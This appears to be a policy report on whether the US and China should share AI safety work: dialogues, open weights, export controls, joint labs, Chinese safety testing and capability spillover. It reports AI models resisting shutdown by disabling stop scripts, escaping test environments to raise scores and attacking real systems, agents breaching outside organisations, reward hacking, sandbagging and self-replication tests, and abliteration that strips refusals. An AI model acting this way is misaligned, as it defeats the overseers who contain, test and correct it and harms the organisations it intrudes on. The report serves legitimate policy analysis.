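The prestige objection is that a joint safety announcement could improve China's standing in other countries. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Beijing's governance initiatives already improve its reputation and spread rules that help Chinese companies sell abroad while raising costs for American ones. But their argument is mainly about China's multilateral proposals, and a closed meeting of engineers offers much less to advertise than a summit or a new international body.

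Beijing has the opposite suspicion. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The columnist wants each side to see enough of the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness, and does not ask for trust or a package deal.

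Experts can do some of this work through unofficial dialogue, which gives neither government much to boast about. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that experts from Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have met 14 times since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terminology. This groundwork is useful but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

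### Where each proposal stops

None of these proposals would send a Chinese lab the weights of an American frontier model, but they differ on whether to share less sensitive work, such as a test that measures how well a model can attack a power company's computers.

RAND would withhold the test itself and discuss who should run such tests and what should follow from a bad result. Sheehan would discuss how to design the test, but would keep to general approaches if the details came too close to instructions for building the capability. Liu would settle what counts as a dangerous score, but he expressly excludes sharing core technology or model parameters (weights). Xiao would go furthest, by setting up a standing technical group to compare evaluation methods and a way for the two sides to warn each other of flaws in AI systems.

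The American government has moved towards Sheehan's version, at least in its announcements. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). But Trump set a limit after the September summit, saying of the American lead, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

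Access to a finished model is harder to judge, because a Chinese institute could test an American model through a supervised connection without receiving its weights. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) would keep access to American models off the agenda, along with export controls and open-source policy. Anthropic has already turned down a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

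## The case for open or joint development

Some people want wider sharing than either Sheehan or Xiao proposes, and they have two quite different plans. Advocates of openness want labs to publish their research and weights, so that no company or state controls the best models. Others want countries to do the most dangerous work together in one well-guarded laboratory, which might require a ban on building powerful models anywhere else.

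### Why publish the weights

Much of the case for openness is about who controls AI. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). A company with a closed model can raise its price or cut off a customer, and its government can order it to do so. Foreign users of Claude Fable 5 lost access this way in June 2026. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer or its government later decides.

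Delangue also spoke from experience. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his team tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. A closed lab could avoid this problem by lifting some safeguards for vetted defenders, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview, but it would have to vet them before the attack. Both defenders and attackers can use open-weight models without anyone's approval.

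Open weights also reduce how much users must trust the lab. An American hospital can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending patient records to China, and researchers can test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's report. Researchers still can't inspect everything, because most leading Chinese labs publish weights but keep their training data and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A carefully hidden backdoor could also survive a lot of testing.

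Most of this sharing now goes from China to other countries. Chinese labs provide practically all of the up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*. So even if Americans who oppose openness keep their own labs' weights private, they can't stop other Americans, or criminals, from downloading Chinese ones.

### China's offer to other countries

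The Chinese government argues for cooperation mainly on grounds of fairness. Xi Jinping has said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and that no country should develop it alone, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). In July 2026 he announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says that WAICO should help make AI "an international public good". At the conference where Xi announced WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology.

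Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July, and the organization now has 38 founding members. In November, China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it is unclear whether WAICO came into being that day.

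WAICO's members include Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. No G7 or EU country was among the original 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Klerk says WAICO will help members exchange experience and technology, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. This could be valuable to a health ministry in Laos. But it would not oblige a Chinese lab to share its weights or its tests for dangerous capabilities, and without the United States, WAICO can do little about sharing between the two leading countries.

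Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A Fudan University scholar, writing in the state-run Global Times, goes further and accuses Washington of "hegemonic anxiety". The scholar argues that American officials treat a shrinking lead as an attack on national security. In this account, they restrict China, China works harder to become self-reliant, and Washington sees a new threat and adds more restrictions. The scholar also fears that Washington could use the language of arms control to write its present advantage into international rules.

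Amodei openly defends export controls because they protect an American lead. He and his Chinese critics disagree about whether that lead makes anyone else safer. The Fudan scholar's practical requests are modest: incident reporting, emergency channels, tests for agents that exceed their permissions, and human control of critical systems. None requires open weights or a joint laboratory. Someone could fully accept the complaint about American dominance and oppose the chip controls without wanting either country to publish its most dangerous models.

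### Who gains from the warnings

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, makes a related charge against American companies in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He accepts that many of their safety concerns are sincere. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on their models, want to go public, and are losing some of their advantage to cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Axios reported in July 2026 that both companies were warning American policymakers about those models.

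Safety rules can help a large company even if it must obey them. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded labs can most easily afford extensive testing and outside checks. A smaller rival may have to leave the market. Von Thun therefore warns against letting the companies "form a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the American labs' requests for a slowdown "very suspicious", though she thinks they have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

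A lab's warning can be true even if the lab profits from it. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, whatever OpenAI might gain from regulation. The conflict of interest matters more when governments choose a remedy. A limit on the pace of all frontier development would slow Anthropic along with its competitors, but a ban on open-weight releases would barely hurt Anthropic, because it sells closed models. Legislators should want much better independent evidence before they adopt such a ban on a closed lab's advice.

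They should be equally careful with advice from the other side, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models and Chinese labs win customers by giving weights away. Von Thun would rather have public authorities set the rules, and points to the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate and secure them, test them against attack, and report serious incidents.

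### After the weights are out

The main objection to openness is that nobody can recall released weights. Many "abliterated" versions, with the refusals removed, are already available on Hugging Face. Supporters say these versions help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, finds this plausible but thinks the potential harm outweighs this benefit, since nobody can easily prevent misuse of a public model.

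Hackers use open-weight models in real attacks. In October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model. Closed models have done serious damage too, as the Hugging Face attack showed, but their owners can at least shut down an account or switch off the model.

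A developer can also weaken a dangerous ability before release. Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. This is probably better protection than training a model to refuse. Flick notes that abliteration removes refusals without making a model more capable, so an attacker would have to train the missing skill back in. How far developers can take this is uncertain, because finding a software flaw helps both those who repair it and those who exploit it. A model without the skill would be a worse defensive tool, which would undercut Delangue's argument.

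Developers can also warn defenders before releasing a model. Before Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems. Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones by some months, so defenders with access to a closed model can use that time to fix flaws. This works less well for biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, expects models to become capable enough in cyber, and soon in biology, to do harm. If he is right, publishing every model will become much harder to justify.

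### The limits of Chinese openness

Chinese practice is already less open than the speeches suggest. In July 2026 Xi called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but in the same speech asked them to keep AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. So far Beijing has had practical reasons to allow open releases, which bring Chinese companies publicity, investors and talent, and may direct business to Chinese cloud services. Open releases also let companies that are short of chips reach users they could not serve on their own computers.

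Some companies have already moved away from open releases. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its top models closed. In spring 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of its best model for the first time, apparently for business reasons. It has also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

The Chinese government is also considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI models, including open ones. Ministry officials discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in the summer of 2026, according to Reuters' *Beijing weighs curbs on overseas access to China's advanced AI models*. They also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak proprietary AI technology.

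The export controls that two ministries proposed in October 2026 would require a licence to export a model's weights or other core technology if the model met any one of these tests:

- its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the size threshold. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the draft would also ban exports of AI technology that both generates malicious code beyond set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar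 PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December.

The commerce ministry promises automatic licences for exports involving open-source AI, and much depends on how officials use them. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the system will be little more than extra paperwork or a new way to control open-source AI. The exemption for technology that is already public gives labs a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

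China's commerce ministry says its draft export curbs on AI are meant to keep the technology under human control and prevent attacks on infrastructure and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). American officials give much the same reasons for their restrictions. A government can sincerely favour open release of ordinary models while restricting dangerous ones, but the draft makes it harder to argue that American restrictions are only about dominance. People who build on Chinese models can keep the weights they have, but the draft means they can't count on getting the next version.

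### One laboratory for the most dangerous work

A joint laboratory is meant to end the race. If American and Chinese scientists built the most dangerous systems together, neither country would have to fear that the other would build them first. The laboratory could stop for six months to investigate a problem without a rival overtaking it. But this works only if nobody builds the same systems elsewhere.

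Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis accept this consequence in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). They propose that member states jointly support a highly secure institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits of the consortium's work. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban.

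MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest a commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out during the Cold War and set up a competing network. An AI project organized the same way could pool allied money and talent, but if China stayed out too, the race with China would continue.

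A joint laboratory that included China would have to solve problems of security and membership. The host country could seize the building and the computers. A neutral host might be less tempted to do so, but it would need an enormous supply of chips and electricity. Members could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key so that no country could unlock them alone, but somebody would still have to decrypt the weights to run the model and could then try to copy them. Deciding which countries to admit would also be difficult, because any excluded country might continue developing AI on its own, while each additional member would be another possible source of leaks.

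Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to be pursuing such a laboratory. WAICO's joint research projects are a much looser arrangement, and Trump has said he does not want to share the American lead.

The two governments would also need a lot of trust before putting their best researchers and models in one place, yet the laboratory is supposed to create that trust. Supporters could begin with less sensitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government AI project could work with other countries on verification technology, because everyone gains from a common standard. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions while they competed. Such work could build confidence without exposing a frontier model, though the race would continue in the meantime.

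Advocates of openness also have reason to object to a single laboratory with a legal monopoly. It would be an extreme case of the concentrated power that worries Delangue, and if its scientists misjudged a risk, no independent competitor would be working at the same level to notice.

Finally, a member could leave and take what its scientists had learned. It would lose access to the shared computers and to later models, and its knowledge would soon be out of date. Those losses would deter a country that is short of chips more than one that has plenty. China has much less computing power than the United States, so it would have at least as much reason to fear that its partner would leave and continue alone. Putting most of the computers in a third country would reduce the American advantage, but the United States would have to give up much of its lead before knowing whether the partnership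 would last.

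## What is known about Chinese AI labs

Whether to share sensitive work with a Chinese lab depends partly on what the lab would do with it. Outsiders know a fair amount about a lab's competence because they can test its released models and read its safety policies. They know much less about its independence from the government, since they rarely see what happens when an official asks a company for something.

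### Safety testing in China

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses 18 models for seven kinds of danger. Six of the models came from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek, nine from American companies and one from the French company Mistral. The lab did not include any of its own models.

For each danger, the researchers considered who might cause the harm, in what setting, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They then applied the yellow and red lines from the lab's risk framework. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or use until the risk is under control. Models below the yellow line are in the green zone and can go into routine use, with monitoring.

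| Danger | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Breaking into servers to find a hidden piece of text; turning a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's objective while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying its own weights and software to another machine without supervision | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
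| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; doing badly on a test on purpose | Mostly green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Mostly yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Correcting laboratory procedures; knowledge of hazards; refusing dangerous requests | Possibly yellow for most models |
| Collusion | Several agents working together to commit fraud | No zone given |

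No model crossed a red line, but the lab found that newer models tended to have worse safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion. It also called for much closer study of biology and chemistry before drawing firmer conclusions. All 18 models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The study is decent evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab would be a competent testing partner. The lab ran the same tests on Chinese and foreign models and acknowledged where the results were inconclusive. It also used Inspect, free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), so British and Chinese testers already share some tools. But the lab is a research institute, and its careful testing of DeepSeek's models isn't evidence that DeepSeek tests them carefully too.

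More recent Chinese assessments are more pessimistic. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but protection against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The state think tank CAICT has published findings that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The same newsletter reports that CAICT considers loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it thinks this is unlikely in the near term. CAICT invites Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. If registration is voluntary, a company with a poorly protected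 model can choose not to register.

China has a growing group of researchers who work on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the subject over the previous six months, and identified 11 groups that had written a substantial share of them. The papers covered topics such as making models forget dangerous knowledge and testing whether models seek power. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), by researchers from institutions including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented another set of tests for frontier risks. A foreign institute could find plenty of people in China who understand the subject. Paper counts are much weaker evidence about the companies, since a university group can publish good work that no company uses.

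The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to a national safety institute, hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. There, the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) argues that the association faces obstacles in turning its ambition into influence. The association can introduce foreigners to competent people, but it may not be able to make a Chinese company delay a model.

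### Tests of the companies' models

Foreign governments have tested some of the companies' models themselves. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly measured how well Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. They tested it after its launch but before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

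In the first test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a Z.AI model that had been the best open-weight model for cyberattack in June. The score gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws.

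The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with a decent security team would be harder to attack.

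Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the scores cannot be used to compare what ordinary customers could do with each model. But the finding about Kimi K3 reflects poorly on Moonshot AI's care, because the company was about to let anyone download a model that would help with an attack. Moonshot AI later reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the company's practice has improved.

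American tests of DeepSeek have focused on its models' capabilities. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. An earlier CAISI evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. A capability gap affects how much DeepSeek would gain from American work, but it isn't evidence of whether DeepSeek would keep an agreement.

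CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, and its 2025 report on DeepSeek called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025). This is a reason to examine which tests CAISI chooses and what it emphasizes, but not to dismiss its numbers. The Kimi K3 results are more credible than most because a second government took part and because Carnegie Mellon University publishes the first test, so anyone can run it.

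*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and concludes from Chinese models' capabilities that Chinese advanced AI is a serious and growing threat to American national security. Trusting the wrong lab is more dangerous when its models are more capable, but greater capability doesn't make a lab less trustworthy; if it did, Anthropic and OpenAI would be the least trustworthy labs.

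Z.AI has a comparatively good public record because it issued security warnings before the release of GLM-5.3 and has a risk framework for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues list five contributors to the framework from Concordia AI and three from Z.AI, so outside specialists probably did much of the work. Concordia AI reports that ByteDance has set up a safety department and that DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing the task properly. Neither the Shanghai tests nor the American ones covered MiniMax or StepFun, so a partner would have less evidence about either company.

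Some outsiders grade companies' written safety policies instead of their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these documents against a published list of criteria, and notes that twelve companies had issued such a framework by then. A framework typically describes how the company looks for risks, how much capability it considers too dangerous, when it would pause and who would decide. Grading can show that a policy is vague, but not that the company follows it. To check that, a partner would need test results, incident reports or inspectors inside the company.

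### What the state can demand of a lab

Even a competent lab may be unable to keep its own government from obtaining sensitive work shared with the lab. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. Under Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must also cooperate when police or state security bodies need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first go through an approval procedure, but Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so a company that objected would have little hope of outside protection.

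These laws are good evidence that a private promise from a Chinese lab would not bind the state. They do not show how often agencies use their powers, or whether any agency has asked an AI company for a foreign partner's research.

There is little public evidence of actual cooperation between Chinese AI labs and the Chinese government. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened* reports that an American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. That allegation comes from one official of a rival government. In their advisory on illicit distillation, American agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). Awareness would not show that the government ordered it.

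State influence is easier to see in what the models will discuss. CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This pattern fits a company that follows domestic censorship rules and otherwise tries to sell a useful product. It shows that Moonshot AI obeys the state on speech, as Chinese law requires. It does not show whether the company would pass on a foreign lab's secrets, though it will not reassure anyone who already doubts the company's independence.

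Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment has described "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue but warns that the Party wants AI as a source of national strength, which seriously constrains what individual companies and scientists can do. It also considers parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety unsafe by the standards of freer societies. This supports RAND's concern that a technique for controlling models can also instil Party ideology.

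### Binding rules and voluntary guidance

Beijing uses its power over companies for safety as well as censorship. China's 2023 rules on generative AI make providers responsible for what their models produce, and require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. Webster notes that the rules commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Officials can make the whole industry wait. Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while regulators finished the rules, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

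The 2023 rules apply only to services offered to the public in China. They exempt models that a company develops and uses internally, although the attack on Hugging Face began with internal use.

Newer rules cover particular products. China has banned AI companions for minors, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. In May 2026 three government bodies issued a policy on agents that names loss of control during operation as a security risk. It requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper agent behaviour, and says users should keep the final decision. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first, according to The Standard.

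The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which TC260 published in September 2026, is much broader but voluntary. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says research institutes and companies helped write it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Carnegie Endowment calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treats the framework's previous version as a guide to how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think about AI risks.

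TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shows how far official Chinese thinking on AI safety has moved towards the concerns of American safety researchers. It describes models that did not shut down when told to, or that disabled the script that would have stopped them. It acknowledges the weaknesses of open-weight models, even though China favours them, and criticises closed models because their safeguards are hard for outsiders to audit.

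The framework's advice on agents is fairly practical, and an American security engineer could agree with most of it. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares the advice to personnel management. Under the framework, an organisation should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also grades risks on a five-level scale.

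Other parts are about the interests of the Chinese state. TC260 lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews points out that the list also includes threats to ideological security.

The framework is good evidence that Chinese regulators and their advisers understand the danger of losing control of AI, but weak evidence about the labs, because none of them has to follow it. A foreign partner could reasonably ask a Chinese company which of the recommendations it follows and how it checks that it does. The mandatory standard for agents would be a better reason for confidence in the labs if it turns out to be strict and regulators enforce it.

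### When officials want a say over releases

In July 2026, Reuters cited anonymous sources in reporting that officials had met companies to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Straits Times article that carried the report, says that concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the push to protect Chinese AI. Two ministries proposed export controls in October, which makes the report more believable but does not confirm what anyone said at the meetings.

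Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, argues in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* that Beijing is prepared to slow model releases because it expects a contest lasting a decade. In her view, the contest is over whose AI the developing world runs on, who sets the global rules and whose industries use AI best. A government with those priorities could accept a delay for safety more easily than one that thinks every month matters. It would also have a reason to keep control over what its companies share with foreigners.

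The interim registration rule already affects joint work. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it licenses the weights of a listed model to a foreigner, even if the transfer had already begun, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The draft controls also cover intermediate copies of a model, source code, designs and training methods, and would ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data". According to the firm, the commerce ministry has given assurances that most AI technology could still leave China freely. But Akin noted that, as of 20 November, the question of which activities companies must register was still unsettled.

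An American lab could therefore send a Chinese partner the details of a new safety technique and then find that the partner needs official permission to send its own results back. The two labs could reduce this risk by exchanging material in stages, or by publishing it, since public technology is exempt. With either approach, officials could still ask the Chinese lab for what it had already received.

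### The order against DeepSeek

The US government has acted on its doubts about DeepSeek's independence. On 24 July 2026, Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. His department made the order public on 19 October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). It does not apply to the military or intelligence agencies, which have their own procedures, and it does not stop private citizens from using DeepSeek, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year.

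The department's main concern is that Chinese intelligence might obtain sensitive information that federal employees type into DeepSeek's app and combine it with public information. DeepSeek has servers in China, and the department says that Chinese law gives the government extensive access to private companies' systems. The department also says that the company may track its users, that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, and that researchers found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* also lists inaccurate, biased or harmful answers as a risk.

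The concern about data is persuasive for DeepSeek's own app but much weaker for a copy of the model that an American company runs on its own computers. A hidden backdoor in the model could justify banning those copies too, but the flaws in the iPhone app are not evidence of one, because a badly secured app can use a sound model.

In the accounts by IBTimes UK and MeriTalk, the department cites risks but no case in which DeepSeek handed American data to Chinese intelligence. Those risks may well be enough to justify a purchasing rule, since federal agencies can use other chatbots and lose little by avoiding a supplier they can't check. Refusing to exchange warnings about dangerous behaviour in AI agents could harm them much more, and a warning can leave out the private data that worries the department.

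Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded that China opposes stretching the concept of national security too far and politicising technology and trade, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. In her answer, she did not address whether Chinese law would allow the government to take the data.

### How the American labs look from Beijing

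A Chinese institute also has reasons to hesitate before trusting an American lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have each disclosed that their models entered outside organisations' systems without authorisation in 2026. The companies did not intend this, so the incidents are evidence about their competence rather than their motives, and show that even wealthy labs with large safety teams can fail to contain their models.

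Chinese officials have spoken publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard. Two weeks later, when asked about warnings from American AI researchers, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and that safeguards had to keep AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports. Although China gains diplomatically from making these claims, they are true.

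American companies' independence from their government is also open to question, as the Commerce Department's letter about Claude Fable 5 showed. They are better able to resist than Chinese companies because they can challenge their government in court and in the press, but a foreign partner could lose its access long before a court ruled.

Chinese models may have caused fewer reported accidents because they are less capable or because their labs disclose less, so the incidents do not show that Chinese labs are safer. In August 2026, Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a UK AISI test environment, according to researchers cited by The Standard. The public learned of this from researchers outside Moonshot AI, and the company did not respond to Reuters' questions about it. One incident is not enough to compare the two countries' labs, but it shows that a Chinese model can also escape a test environment.

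The American labs' disclosures count somewhat in their favour, since a partner can learn from a failure only if it hears about it. Chinese standards writers appear to have learned from such disclosures. TC260 cites industry reports of models that broke out of their test environments to improve their scores and then intruded into real systems. It names no company, but uses the reports to warn Chinese developers that the same could happen to them.

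## Whether safety research also passes on dangerous capability

A Chinese lab's intentions matter less if the work it receives can't make its models more powerful, but some safety research can do so as a side effect. This gain in power, called capability spillover (or "capability externality" in some papers), is the main technical objection to sharing safety research with a rival. Its size varies widely between kinds of research.

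### A safety method that made models more useful

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it partly for safety, to teach a model what people want when nobody can write that down as a rule.

After its first round of training, a model has only learned to predict text. If someone asks it how to treat a burn, it may reply with more questions about burns, because lists of questions are common online. RLHF changes this in stages. People compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

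If raters prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse. But raters also prefer clear answers that do what the user asked, so the same training makes the model a better product.

Bucknall and colleagues give RLHF as their example of capability spillover. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on how models learn from specialised feedback, aims to improve reward models for the sake of safety. It acknowledges that better reward models may also make advanced AI more capable and so hasten its dangers.

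The safety gain from RLHF is also incomplete. Bucknall and colleagues note that users can still trick models trained this way into giving forbidden answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) warns that a chatbot trained to win users' approval can learn to pander to their opinions. A lab that received an improved version of RLHF might therefore get a model that was much more useful but only somewhat safer.

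Work on truthfulness can also make models more capable, according to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), presumably because a model that gets its facts right is better at most tasks. The paper recommends that safety researchers report how their methods affect a model's general abilities as well as its safety, and try to improve the balance between the two. Anyone applying Sheehan's test, which favours sharing a technique that adds a lot of safety and little capability, would need these reports.

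Some safety methods probably pass on much less dangerous capability. For example, training a model to forget how to grow a dangerous virus removes an ability. But the training material has to identify the knowledge to remove, and a good list of that knowledge would help someone planning an attack.

### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues asked how risky it would be for rivals to work together on verification, protocols (written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents), infrastructure (including testing software and shared computers) and evaluations.

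Two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues identify concern capability. Joint research might advance the best models everywhere, or it might mainly help the rival. If it improves American and Chinese models equally, the American lead stays the same, but both countries' models become more dangerous. Someone who cares only about the lead could accept that, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that someone who fears accidents might oppose the research even if Americans did it alone.

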